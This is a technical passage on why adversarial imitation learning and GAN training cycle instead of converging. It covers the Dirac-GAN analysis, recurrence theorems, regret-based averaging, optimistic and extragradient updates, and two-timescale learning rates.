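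With finite steps, the outcome depends on whether the players update simultaneously or alternately. If they update simultaneously, each step multiplies small displacements from the rest point by √(1 + h²ℓ′(0)²), which is greater than 1 for every learning rate h. For h = 0.1 and the logistic payoff, a full turn around the rest point takes about 126 steps and increases the distance by about 17%, so the run spirals outwards. If the players alternate, each update shifts one parameter by an amount that, near the rest point, depends only on the other. Each shift preserves area, so the combined update does too, and its two eigenvalues multiply to 1. Mescheder and colleagues show that both eigenvalues have absolute value exactly 1 as long as the learning rate isn't too large (up to h = 4 for one logistic step each). In their experiments, alternating updates settled into stable cycles with no sign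 of convergence. GAIL alternates, so in a game like this one it should circle rather than spiral outwards.

The choice of reward has a subtle effect here. With the reward log D, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for stronger early gradients, the eigenvalues are still ±0.5i. But Mescheder and colleagues found that the continuous-time system now converges, extremely slowly. A short calculation shows where this comes from. Under this reward the generator's equation becomes dθ/dt = w(1 − D(θ)), while the classifier's is still dw/dt = −θ D(θ). The squared distance θ² + w² then changes at the rate

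2wθ(1 − 2D(θ))

This rate is never positive, since D(θ) is above one half when wθ is positive and below it when wθ is negative. Near the rest point the rate is about −(wθ)², which is fourth order in the distance, so the eigenvalues don't capture it. Averaged over a turn, the distance falls like √(8/t), so halving it takes three times as long as the run has already taken. In practice, this would be hard to distinguish from circling.

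The Dirac-GAN remains a standard test case. In *Controlled-Minimax*, the unmodified baseline still oscillates around its rest point with constant amplitude.

### Where damping comes from

A year before the Dirac-GAN appeared, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that, under suitable conditions, a GAN that starts near the desired state converges to it exponentially fast. This result and the Dirac-GAN result are both correct, although they appear to conflict, and comparing them shows what the damping depends on.

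Nagarajan and Kolter could not rely on the usual theory of convex-concave games. Even with a linear generator and a linear classifier, the payoff can be concave in the generator's parameters arbitrarily close to the desired state, so the generator is minimising a function that curves the wrong way. At the desired state itself, though, this problem disappears. The classifier gives every sample the same score there, so all generators tie and the generator's own block of J is zero. The Jacobian, with the classifier's parameters first, is

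J = [ 2ℓ″(0)K, ℓ′(0)P ; −ℓ′(0)Pᵀ, 0 ]

The matrix P describes how the generator's parameters affect the classifier's gradient, and it produces the rotation. K measures how strongly the classifier's parameters affect its scores on the real data. If the classifier has one parameter, K is the square of the score's rate of change with respect to that parameter, averaged over the real data. If it has several, K is a matrix, and each entry is the average product of the rates of change for a pair of parameters.

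So the generator contributes no damping at all, and everything depends on the classifier's block. Two things can make that block vanish:

- The payoff may have no curvature. For the linear payoff ℓ″(0) = 0, so there is no damping whatever the data look like. For the logistic payoff ℓ″(0) = −1/4.
- The classifier may have a parameter that changes its scores without changing them anywhere on the data. In the Dirac-GAN this is the slope w. All the data are at x = 0, where the score wx is zero for every w, so K = 0.

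Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem excludes both. It assumes that the generator can produce the real distribution exactly and that the classifier is then neutral on it. The payoff must be curved, with ℓ″(0) < 0 and ℓ′(0) ≠ 0. If changing the parameters in some direction has no effect to second order, it must have no effect at all, so moving in that direction only leads to equivalent solutions. Finally, every generator close to the right one must produce samples in exactly the same region as the real data. The Dirac-GAN violates this last condition, because a generator at θ = 0.01 never produces the number 0. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images violate it too, since they occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The classifier's slope in directions leading off such a surface need not be zero.

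The overlap condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the real data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the generator stretches the same distribution by a factor a, and the classifier's score is wx². A generator with a = 1.1 produces samples outside the range of the data, yet the system converges with the logistic payoff. The classifier's only parameter, w, changes the score almost everywhere on the data, so K isn't zero. With the linear payoff, the same system orbits forever.

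Imitating a deterministic expert with continuous actions raises the same problem as the Dirac-GAN. If a controller always applies the same torque in the same state, its state-action pairs lie on a surface with one action for each state. The demonstrations determine the classifier's score on that surface, but not how steeply the score rises or falls as the action changes, and that slope determines which way the policy moves. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, which proposed an alternative to adversarial imitation in 2025, starts from a related problem. The region that the policy visits keeps moving during training, so an update can take it to places covered neither by the demonstrations nor by the samples the classifier was trained on, where the classifier's output, and therefore the reward, is arbitrary.

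### The one-state game with a linear payoff

In the one-state game, the expert and the learner pick action 1 with probabilities p and q = sigmoid(θ), and the linear payoff is (p − q)u. Each of the classifier's two scores moves at the rate p − q in its own direction, so with equal learning rates their difference u and the policy's parameter θ follow

du/dt = 2(p − q)

dθ/dt = q(1 − q)u

Let p be ½. The quantity

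u²/2 + 2 cosh θ

then stays constant, where cosh θ is the average of exp(θ) and exp(−θ). To check this, note that the first term changes at the rate 2u(½ − q), and the second at the rate 2 sinh θ · q(1 − q)u, which works out to 2u(q − ½). The curves on which this quantity is constant are closed loops around the rest point u = θ = 0, so every run that starts elsewhere repeats itself exactly.

For example, suppose the learner starts at θ = 2, where it picks action 1 with probability 0.88, and the scores start equal. The constant is then 2 cosh 2 = 7.52. The classifier starts to favour action 2, and the learner moves towards it. When the learner reaches q = ½ and matches the expert, u²/2 must equal 5.52, so u is −3.32. The reward favours action 2 most strongly at this point, so the learner continues past the expert's policy to θ = −2, where it picks action 1 with probability 0.12, before it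 turns around.

Near the rest point, the equations are approximately du/dt = −θ/2 and dθ/dt = u/4. The eigenvalues are ±0.354i, so a small loop takes about 18 units of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Both players' actions cover the same two options throughout, but this overlap does not damp the cycling because the payoff has no curvature.

### The same game with a logistic payoff

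Now let the classifier train with cross-entropy and let the policy use AIRL's reward, which is the score w_i itself. The policy's equation stays the same, and the scores now follow

dw1/dt = p(1 − D(1)) − q D(1)

dw2/dt = (1 − p)(1 − D(2)) − (1 − q) D(2)

Suppose the policies already match at p = q = ½, but w1 is 1. Then D(1) is 0.73, and w1 falls at the rate 0.23 because cross-entropy penalises the classifier for being overconfident about action 1. Under the linear payoff, w1 would stay at 1.

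For p = ½, the linearised equations are du/dt = −u/4 − θ/4 and dθ/dt = u/4. The eigenvalues are −0.125 ± 0.217i, and the sum of the scores decays separately at the rate 0.25. Runs that start near the equilibrium spiral inwards, and each full turn shrinks their distance from it to about 3% of what it was at the start of that turn.

GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) rises half as steeply with the score near D = ½, so the policy reacts half as strongly. The eigenvalues become −0.125 ± 0.125i, so the damping is the same but the rotation is slower. The reward log D has the same slope at D = ½ and gives the same eigenvalues. This agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's observation that the two GAN rewards share a Jacobian at the desired state.

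The more deterministic the expert, the weaker the damping.

| p | Eigenvalues, linear payoff | Slow pair, logistic payoff with AIRL's reward | Time to halve the distance, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.354i | −0.125 ± 0.217i | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | ±0.127i | −0.029 ± 0.061i | 24 |
| 0.99 | ±0.014i | −0.0025 ± 0.0066i | 270 |

The rarer action causes this because its score receives a correction only when someone picks it. Near the rest point, the pull on w2 is therefore (1 − p)w2/2, compared with pw1/2 for the common action. In Nagarajan and Kolter's notation, K is a diagonal matrix with entries p and 1 − p. For any rotating pair of eigenvalues, their theorem guarantees damping of at least a quarter of the smallest entry, which is 0.125 for p = 0.5 and 0.025 for p = 0.9. The values in the table equal or slightly exceed this bound.

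But the rotation also slows, because a sigmoid policy responds weakly when q is close to 1. A learner imitating the 0.99 expert therefore doesn't circle many more times than one imitating the 0.5 expert. After one full turn, only about 9% of its original distance still remains, but that turn takes more than 30 times as long.

If the expert always picks action 1, the circling disappears even with the linear payoff. The classifier's preference for action 1 never decreases, since du/dt = 2(1 − q) ≥ 0, and the learner eventually moves steadily towards q = 1. It can't overshoot because its probability of picking action 1 can't exceed 1.

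### Continuous actions and exploration noise

With continuous actions, a learner can overshoot a deterministic expert because there are wrong actions on both sides of the right one. Suppose there is still one state and the expert always chooses action 0. The learner draws its action from a normal distribution with a learned mean θ and a fixed standard deviation σ, which is its exploration noise. The classifier's score for action a is wa, and the policy again uses AIRL's reward. The policy's expected reward is wθ, so dθ/dt = w.

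The expert's action has the score 0 whatever w is, so the expert's data contribute nothing to the classifier's gradient. The learner's actions contribute

dw/dt = −E[ a D(a) ]

For small w, D(a) is approximately ½ + wa/4. Since the average of a² is θ² + σ², this gives

dw/dt ≈ −θ/2 − (θ² + σ²)w/4

Near the rest point the θ² term is negligible. The eigenvalues s are then the solutions of

s² + (σ²/4)s + 1/2 = 0

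At σ = 0 the eigenvalues are ±0.71i, and the game is the Dirac-GAN with the learner's action in place of the generated number. With GAIL's reward, the equations are identical to the Dirac-GAN's and the eigenvalues are ±0.5i. AIRL's reward adds the same kind of very slow convergence as log D. Any positive σ damps the rotation, because a spread-out learner tries actions on both sides of 0, which exposes errors in the classifier's slope.

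The damping is σ²/8, so it falls quickly as the learner becomes more precise. With σ = 1, the distance halves in 5.5 units of time, which is less than one turn. With σ = 0.1, it takes about 550 units, or 62 turns. Unlike in the two-action game, the rotation speed hardly changes between these two values of σ, so a nearly deterministic learner goes around many times.

This linear classifier only detects errors in the learner's mean. A classifier that could also detect spread would reward the learner for reducing σ, since the expert has no spread. The damping would then weaken as the learner got closer to the expert.

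Noise on both sides helps twice as much. Mescheder and colleagues add normal noise with standard deviation σ to both the real and the generated samples of the Dirac-GAN, and for the logistic payoff their formula gives the eigenvalues

( −σ² ± √(σ⁴ − 4) ) / 4

Nie and Patel arrive at the same expression for a generator that learns the mean of normally distributed data. The rotation disappears once σ² reaches 2. At σ² = 0.01, the rotation is 200 times as strong as the damping, and by their bound, shrinking the error tenfold takes at least 180,000 steps, even at the best learning rate.

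There is some evidence that real GANs are in this weakly damped region. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) trained a GAN on points clustered around a circle and computed the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. Near the equilibrium, most of them were very close to the imaginary axis. The clusters were tight, and the formula above predicts little damping for such data. However, this was a small two-dimensional problem, and it is not direct evidence about policies that act over many steps.

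### Recurrence away from the rest point

Eigenvalues only describe small displacements. For games with a linear payoff, there are also results about runs that start anywhere.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies finite two-player zero-sum games. Both players use follow the regularised leader, which keeps a running total of the payoff each action would have earned and plays the mixture of actions that maximises the expected total minus a convex penalty. If the penalty is negative entropy, this is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that raises the probability of actions in proportion to how well they have done.

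Their theorem requires an interior equilibrium, where both players give every action a positive probability. Almost every run then comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This is weaker than exact repetition, since a run can take a different path each time, but it rules out convergence except for runs that don't move at all.

The proof relies on a theorem by Poincaré. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) state its two conditions in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*: the flow must preserve volume, and every run must stay within a bounded region. A small ball of starting points then moves and deforms over time but keeps its volume. The bounded region has no room for infinitely many separate copies of the ball, one for each time step, so some of them must overlap. It follows that almost all of the points return to the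 ball.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues check both conditions for the differences between the actions' running totals. The dynamics preserve volume because the rate at which a player's totals change depends only on the opponent's play, not on the player's own totals. The runs stay bounded because a measure of distance from the equilibrium remains constant, as u²/2 + 2 cosh θ does in the one-state game.

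The logistic classifier doesn't satisfy the first condition. In the one-state game, the trace of the Jacobian at the desired state is −½ for every p, so a small ball of starting points shrinks in volume as exp(−t/2) and can't keep returning to where it started.

If there is no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses, and then keep moving among those that remain. But if the only equilibrium is a single action for each player, they converge to it. In imitation learning, even if the expert never uses some actions, circling can still occur among the ones it does use.

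Fiez and colleagues show that recurrence still occurs when the payoffs change periodically, as long as the equilibrium stays the same. They also give examples in which it fails without these requirements.

### Games with hidden bilinear structure

These theorems assume that the players adjust their action probabilities through running totals, whereas a neural network adjusts weights that affect the probabilities indirectly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) addresses part of this difference by studying hidden bilinear games. In these games, a smooth function maps each player's parameters to outputs, and the payoff has the form F(θ)ᵀ U G(φ), where U is a fixed matrix. The payoff is linear in each player's output but need not be convex or concave in the parameters. The linear one-state game has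 this structure, with a sigmoid as the policy's smooth function.

When both players have two actions and the hidden game has a single, fully mixed equilibrium, Flokas and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training in continuous time is periodic from every safe starting point. A starting point is safe if neither player's function is flat there and each player could reach its equilibrium probability by following the gradient of its own function. In the one-state game, every starting point is safe because a sigmoid is never flat and reaches every probability strictly between 0 and 1. For that game, their general formula for the conserved quantity reduces to half of (u²/2 + 2 cosh θ), plus a constant.

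They prove Poincaré recurrence when there are more actions, but only if each output has its own parameters and, in the main case, is a sigmoid of them. This is a severe restriction for imitation learning, where a network's weights typically affect its behaviour in many states.

From unsafe starting points, a run can instead converge to the wrong policy. Flokas and colleagues construct functions with local optima at which a player gets stuck, so that a whole region of starting points leads to rest points that are not equilibria of the hidden game.

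When the players take finite simultaneous steps, with sigmoid outputs and safe starting points, the conserved quantity never decreases from one step to the next, so training still can't reach the equilibrium unless it starts there.

### What sampling noise does to a cycle

All these results assume exact gradients. GAIL estimates its gradients from a limited number of runs in the environment, and the noise in those estimates matters most where no damping counteracts it.

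*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds constant random noise to the game f = xy. Without noise, the players circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance, but the noise makes their mean squared distance from it grow in proportion to time. A run may drift inwards by chance, but the expected time until it gets closer to the equilibrium than it started is infinite. In a comparison game where each player is pulled straight towards the equilibrium, the same noise only makes the players fluctuate around it, at a typical distance equal to the noise level.

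*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) finds the corresponding drift towards extreme strategies in games with finitely many actions. When the game would be recurrent without noise, adding noise makes the previously constant measure of distance grow without limit on average. Each player comes arbitrarily close to playing a single action in finite time, but doesn't settle there. In a one-state game of this type, the learner would spend long periods choosing almost only action 1 or almost only action 2, even if the expert chose each action half the time.

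Both analyses keep the learning rate constant. If it shrinks over time instead, the noise fades. Cauvin and colleagues conjecture that play then approaches some constant distance from the equilibrium, so the players would still circle.

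## Why the average policy can converge when the last one does not

In the one-state game with p = ½ and a linear payoff, a learner that starts at θ = 2 circles forever, but the average of q over a full loop is exactly ½, the expert's probability. The classifier's equation is du/dt = 2(p − q), and the score difference u returns to its old value after each loop, so p − q must average to zero. The policy's equation makes u the rate of change of a function of θ. That function also returns to its old value after each loop, so u averages to zero too. The average pair is therefore the saddle point, although the players never converge to it.

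If training stops at time T, partway through a loop, the average differs from p by (u(0) − u(T))/(2T). In this run u starts at 0 and stays between −3.32 and 3.32, so the error is at most 1.66/T.

### Regret

The same thing happens in games whose runs never close a loop, as long as both players have low regret. A player's regret after K rounds is how much better it would have done with the best single choice in every round, given what its opponent did. Let ρ_k be the policy's occupancy measure in round k and r_k the reward. Write the linear payoff as f(ρ, r), the sum of (ρ_E − ρ) r over all state-action pairs. The policy lowers the payoff and the classifier raises it, so their regrets are

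R_policy = Σₖ f(ρ_k, r_k) − min over ρ of Σₖ f(ρ, r_k)

R_classifier = max over r of Σₖ f(ρ_k, r) − Σₖ f(ρ_k, r_k)

When we add the two, the payoffs from the actual rounds cancel. Since f is linear in each argument, averaging payoffs over rounds gives the same result as taking the payoff of the average choice. Dividing by K therefore gives

max over r of f(ρ̄, r) − min over ρ of f(ρ, r̄) = (R_policy + R_classifier)/K

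where ρ̄ and r̄ are averages over the rounds. The left side is the total that the players could gain by changing alone from the average pair. If both regrets grow more slowly than K, this total shrinks to zero. As with any approximate saddle point, the same total also bounds the worst-case imitation gap, here that of ρ̄. Nothing here requires ρ_k to settle down. If the payoff is curved but still convex in ρ and concave in the classifier, the equality becomes "at most" and the conclusion stands.

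Ordinary gradient steps have low regret if the choices are bounded and the steps are small. Suppose a player chooses from a convex set of diameter B, its gradients have length at most G, and its learning rate is η. Tracking the distance to any fixed choice from one step to the next gives

regret ≤ B²/(2η) + ηG²K/2

The best learning rate is B/(G√K), which makes the regret at most BG√K. The average pair's error then shrinks like 1/√K, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

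Without these conditions, averaging can fail. In the game f = xy with x and y unbounded, simultaneous steps spiral outwards, and the average of y after K rounds is (x₀ − x_K)/(ηK). If η = 0.1 and the players start at distance 1 from the origin, this average is at most 0.26 after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds the players are at distance 145, and the average can be as large as 1.5.

### Apprenticeship learning as a repeated game

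Syed and Schapire were early to use this argument for imitation. Their rewards are weighted averages of known features, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In each round, the algorithm updates the weights with the multiplicative-weights rule. It multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, which is larger the more the expert outscores the learner on that feature, and then rescales the weights. It then solves the full reinforcement learning problem for the new reward. Because each policy is optimal for its round's reward, the policy's regret is never positive, and only the regret of the weights is left.

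With d features, the algorithm needs on the order of log(d)/ε² rounds to reach a gap of ε. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) compares this with Abbeel and Ng's method, whose bound is on the order of (d/ε²) log(d/ε). The algorithm returns a mixture that gives each round's policy the same probability, and this mixture can be substantially better than the expert. Because no feature weight can be negative, a policy that beats the expert on every feature earns more than the expert under every allowed reward. Abbeel and Ng's set contains the negative of each reward, so under their payoff a learner can at best tie with the expert.

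Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, extend the scheme to any goal that is a convex function F of the occupancy measure, such as a divergence from the expert's. A convex function is a maximum of linear ones:

F(ρ) = max over λ of ( λ·ρ − F\*(λ) )

Here F\*(λ) is the largest value of λ·ρ − F(ρ). Minimising F is therefore a game in which one player picks λ and the other runs reinforcement learning on the reward −λ. The value of F at the average occupancy measure exceeds its minimum by at most the sum of the players' average regrets.

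The player that picks λ can follow the leader, which means choosing the best λ against all past policies. With GAIL's logistic payoff, this amounts to training the classifier to its optimum on data from all of those policies. In the one-state game with p = 0.9, a learner that best-responds to a classifier trained only on the latest policy alternates between the two actions, as before, so its average of 0.5 is also wrong. If the classifier instead trains on all past rounds, the learner picks action 1, then action 2, then action 1 eight times. After ten rounds its average is exactly 0.9, although every policy was deterministic.

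Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns about the same problem, in which a classifier trained only on the learner's current strategy can cycle with it indefinitely. Small gradient steps on fresh data are less risky than complete retraining because the classifier's parameters retain the effect of earlier rounds.

Zahavy and colleagues list GAIL as an instance of their scheme, with a classifier trained by follow-the-leader and a Kullback–Leibler divergence as the objective. Ho and Ermon's version minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence (if there is no entropy bonus) and takes one classifier step per round. Its reward also has no upper limit, whereas the regret bounds assume bounded rewards. So the theorem supports GAIL's design but doesn't cover the algorithm that Ho and Ermon run.

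Zahavy and colleagues show why training a new policy on the final reward can fail. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no fixed reward can make an expert who picks action 1 with probability 0.9 uniquely optimal. With an entropy bonus, a fixed reward can do this, as in the linear game with a bonus.

### Learning without solving each problem

Solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round is expensive. The algorithm of Shani and colleagues, OAL, takes only one step per player instead. Both steps are forms of mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that includes multiplicative weights. The regret of the whole procedure is the largest total by which the expert outperforms the learner over K episodes, under any single allowed reward. It satisfies

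Regret ≤ R_policy + R_classifier + 2K · max over r of |r·(ρ_E − ρ̂_E)|

where ρ̂_E is the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure from its recordings. The estimation error counts twice because the algorithm compares the learner with the recordings instead of the expert, and because the expert's own policy might not match the recordings perfectly.

For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and N recorded episodes, the bound per episode is on the order of

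√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N)

with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. More training shrinks only the first term. The result covers problems small enough to store a separate value for each state and action, and the algorithm adds a bonus for visiting rarely tried pairs.

Regret can be low even when the policies swing widely in value, because episodes in which the learner does better than the expert offset those in which it does worse. But if the expert is optimal under the true reward, and that reward is in the allowed set, the learner can never do better, so low regret means that most of the individual policies must be nearly as good as the expert. Persistent swings in value under the true reward therefore require an expert that the learner can sometimes beat, or a set of rewards that leaves out the true one.

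Shani and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on simulated robots with ten expert recordings. It did at least as well as GAIL, and a reward linear in the state features worked almost as well as a neural-network reward. These experiments show that the method works in practice, but they don't test the averaging argument because they track the policy during training and not a mixture.

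### What exactly to average

The regret argument averages the occupancy measures of past policies. The simplest way to obtain this average is to use a mixture policy, which draws one past policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state generally gives a different occupancy measure.

Suppose a learner has to go right twice to reach a goal, and going left ends the episode. One past policy always goes right and the other always goes left. A mixture that picks one of the two with equal probability at the start of each episode reaches the goal half the time. If we average their action probabilities instead, the learner goes right with probability ½ at each step and reaches the goal a quarter of the time.

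A single policy can reproduce the mixture if it weights each past policy by how often that policy visits the state:

π̄(a|s) = Σₖ ρ_k(s,a) / Σₖ ρ_k(s)

Both policies face the first decision, so π̄ goes right there with probability ½. Only the always-right policy reaches the second decision, so π̄ goes right there with probability 1. So π̄ reaches the goal half the time, like the mixture. These weights are hard to estimate in large environments.

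Averaging network weights has even less justification. In the one-state game, θ = 0 and θ = 4 give q = 0.5 and q = 0.98, which average to 0.74, but the average parameter θ = 2 gives 0.88. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (Lei, Nagarajan et al., 2020) notes that the averaging guarantee does not hold for GANs because the payoff is no longer convex and concave in the parameters. A mixture of policies avoids this problem because its occupancy measure is the average by construction. However, the proof still requires both players to have low regret, which is not guaranteed in general for neural networks.

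Even a correct mixture of policies may not produce the desired behaviour. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Under standard training, the policy alternated between walking upright and lying on the ground. A mixture of these behaviours can satisfy the height limit on average without the robot ever walking at the right height. For such tasks, the last iterate has to converge.

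### Steps that look ahead

Two small changes to the gradient step make the last iterate converge in the game f = xy, where x descends and y ascends. The extragradient method first takes a trial step:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with the gradients from the trial point:

x⁺ = x − ηy′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y⁺ = y + ηx′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. A plain simultaneous step multiplies it by 1 + η².

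Optimistic updates avoid the second gradient computation by extrapolating from the previous one:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η(2y_k − y_{k−1})

y_{k+1} = y_k + η(2x_k − x_{k−1})

As the players circle the centre, the gradient turns, and its change from one point to the next points roughly inwards. Adding that change to the current gradient bends the path towards the centre. For η up to ½, the squared distance from the centre is eventually multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 at each step, which is 0.8 when η = 0.4.

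The table shows the squared distance for η = 0.4, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

| Steps | Plain | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The first optimistic step is the same as a plain one because there is no earlier gradient to extrapolate from.

For an existing imitation system, it would be convenient to make only the classifier optimistic and leave the reinforcement learning algorithm alone. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this doesn't work in the game f = xy. Their proof assumes simultaneous updates, though, and GAIL alternates. If x moves first and y then responds to the new x, a single optimistic player is enough. Suppose y is the optimistic one. The round becomes

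x⁺ = x − ηy

y⁺ = y + η(2x⁺ − x) = ηx + (1 − 2η²)y

This map has determinant 1 − η². For η below 1, its eigenvalues are a complex conjugate pair, so both have magnitude √(1 − η²) and the players spiral inwards. The same holds if only x is optimistic.

Noise is a separate problem. If the errors in successive gradient estimates are independent and equally large, the combination 2g_k − g_{k−1} has five times the variance of a single estimate.

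### ReLOAD and constrained control

ReLOAD applies optimistic updates to constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy maximises one reward while keeping the total of another below a limit. The policy's opponent is a multiplier that sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to a saddle point if both players make optimistic mirror-descent steps on the occupancy measure and the multiplier. The learning rate η must be below 1/(2L), where L bounds how fast the gradients can change. They state the condition as η < ½, taking L = 1 because the payoff is linear in each player's choice. But linearity alone doesn't determine L, which grows with the size of the constraint rewards.

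The theorem doesn't cover the neural-network version, which optimises a policy instead of an occupancy measure. This version extrapolates the estimates of long-run reward and limits how far the policy can move in one update. It also keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both that copy and the current network on the same new data, so the difference between them doesn't come from a change in the data.

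The following scores are averages over eight runs with IMPALA, a distributed reinforcement learning algorithm. Each is the task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit.

| Method | Walker, height limit | Reacher, speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard updates | 355 | 437 |
| Optimism with stored gradients | 488 | 22 |
| Fixed multiplier | 357 | 894 |
| ReLOAD without the limit on policy updates | 387 | 842 |
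| ReLOAD | 549 | 938 |

Stored gradients failed on Reacher, which supports the decision to re-evaluate the old network on new data. They had worked nearly as well as ReLOAD on a two-state toy problem, where successive batches are similar. Averaging the parameters of the standard method's network failed even on that toy problem.

The higher-scoring policies violated the limits more, with the average violation rising from 117 to 210 on Reacher and from 5.5 to 38.8 on Walker. On Reacher, each unit of violation lowers the score by only about 0.11 points, so the gain in task reward outweighs the penalty. With another base algorithm, ReLOAD also had the highest average score on three further tasks, but some margins were small. On a humanoid robot, it scored 114 (standard error 44), while standard updates scored 93 (standard error 77).

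The theorem also applies to imitation with a linear payoff, if the players adjust an occupancy measure and a table of bounded rewards and have exact gradients. The reward table then replaces the multiplier, and L is 1 because each player's gradient changes exactly as much as the other player's choice. The experiments apply less well, because ReLOAD's opponent adjusts only one number per constraint and its tests used one constraint at a time, whereas a neural-network classifier has many parameters and a payoff that is not concave in them. Optimism may also be less necessary with a logistic classifier, because its curvature already provides some damping.

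### Turning the average into the last iterate

Last-iterate methods can be slower than averaging. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known rates for zero-sum games. After T rounds, the last iterate of the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods has a worst-case error on the order of 1/√T, while the average iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights has an error on the order of 1/T. Lei and colleagues prove that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights also converges in convex-concave games if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium and takes small steps. Cai and colleagues point out, however, that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

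Their solution is to make each player play its average. A base algorithm proposes a choice x_t, but the player uses the average of all proposals so far. It then observes ū_t, the payoff of each of its options against the opponents' averages. Since payoffs are linear, the player can work out what it would have observed against the opponents' latest proposals:

u_t = t ū_t − (u_1 + … + u_{t−1})

The base algorithm receives u_t and continues as if the players had used their proposals. The last iterate of the new procedure therefore equals the average iterate of the base algorithm, and with optimistic multiplicative weights it achieves the 1/T rate in every round.

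This requires payoffs that are linear in each player's own choice and in the opponents' joint choice. Every player must also use the procedure and see the payoffs of all its options. If players see only the payoff of their chosen action, they have to estimate the rest, and the formula multiplies the error in ū_t by t. Cai and colleagues compensate by collecting a number of samples proportional to t⁴ in stage t, which slows the rate to about T^(−1/5). They leave open how to extend the method to games in which several players act in a shared environment over many steps.

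Imitation with a linear payoff satisfies the linearity condition if the policy player is treated as choosing an occupancy measure. But the reduction adds little there, because a single program controls both players. The program can run the original algorithm and compute the average separately, without recovering anything from noisy observations. With or without the reduction, using the average in the environment requires keeping the past policies or finding a single policy whose occupancy measure equals the average.

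## Step sizes and which player should learn faster

So far, both players have mostly had the same learning rate. Changing the step-size ratio m, the classifier's learning rate divided by the policy's, can remove the circling in some games. Which player should learn faster depends on the payoff. A logistic classifier should learn faster than the policy, but with a linear payoff and an entropy bonus, the policy should learn faster.

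### What the slower player faces

Suppose the classifier learns much faster than the policy. It reaches its best response before the policy has moved noticeably, and then keeps up as the policy changes, so the policy is now the leader and the classifier is the follower. Let y\*(x) be the classifier's best response to the policy x. The policy moves down the gradient of f(x, y) with respect to x at y = y\*(x). That gradient equals the gradient of φ(x), the maximum of f(x, y) over y, because a small change in y at the maximum has no first-order effect on f. The policy therefore performs ordinary gradient descent on φ, and gradient descent on a single function can't cycle.

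In the one-state game with a logistic classifier, the best response is u = log(p/(1 − p)) − θ. With AIRL's reward, the policy's equation becomes

dθ/dt = q(1 − q) ( log(p/(1 − p)) − θ )

and θ moves straight to the expert's log-odds. This is gradient descent on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's choice to the expert's.

Two-timescale stochastic approximation extends this reasoning to noisy gradients. Borkar proved its main theorem in 1997, and *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) bases its GAN result on that theorem. The generator takes steps of size aₙ and the discriminator steps of size bₙ. Both sequences must have an infinite sum, so that the players can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. The ratio aₙ/bₙ must also shrink to zero. For example, aₙ = n^(−0.9) and bₙ = n^(−0.6)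 meet these conditions. The discriminator's step size is then about 8 times the generator's after a thousand steps and about 63 times after a million.

The theorem has further premises:

- The gradients are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate. Networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, violate this.
- The errors in the gradient estimates average to zero given everything that happened before, and their variance is bounded.
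- The parameters stay bounded.
- For every fixed generator, discriminator training converges to a point λ(θ), and λ(θ) is a Lipschitz function of the generator's parameters θ.
- If the discriminator always stays at λ(θ), the generator converges too, to some θ\*.

Under these conditions, the pair converges to (θ\*, λ(θ\*)) with probability one. Borkar required both players' limits to be unique and to attract every starting point. Heusel and colleagues use a later result that requires only that the limits attract nearby points, so under their theorem different runs may converge to different limits. They suggest weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to ensure that such limits exist. They also extend the theorem to the Adam optimiser, assuming that the average squared gradients don't change over time.

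Heusel and colleagues call the limit a local Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is a local saddle point, but the theorem's premises don't guarantee one. In the earlier example f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, a slow x and a fast y satisfy the premises and converge to the origin, which isn't a saddle point. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a leader-follower solution, which need not be a saddle point.

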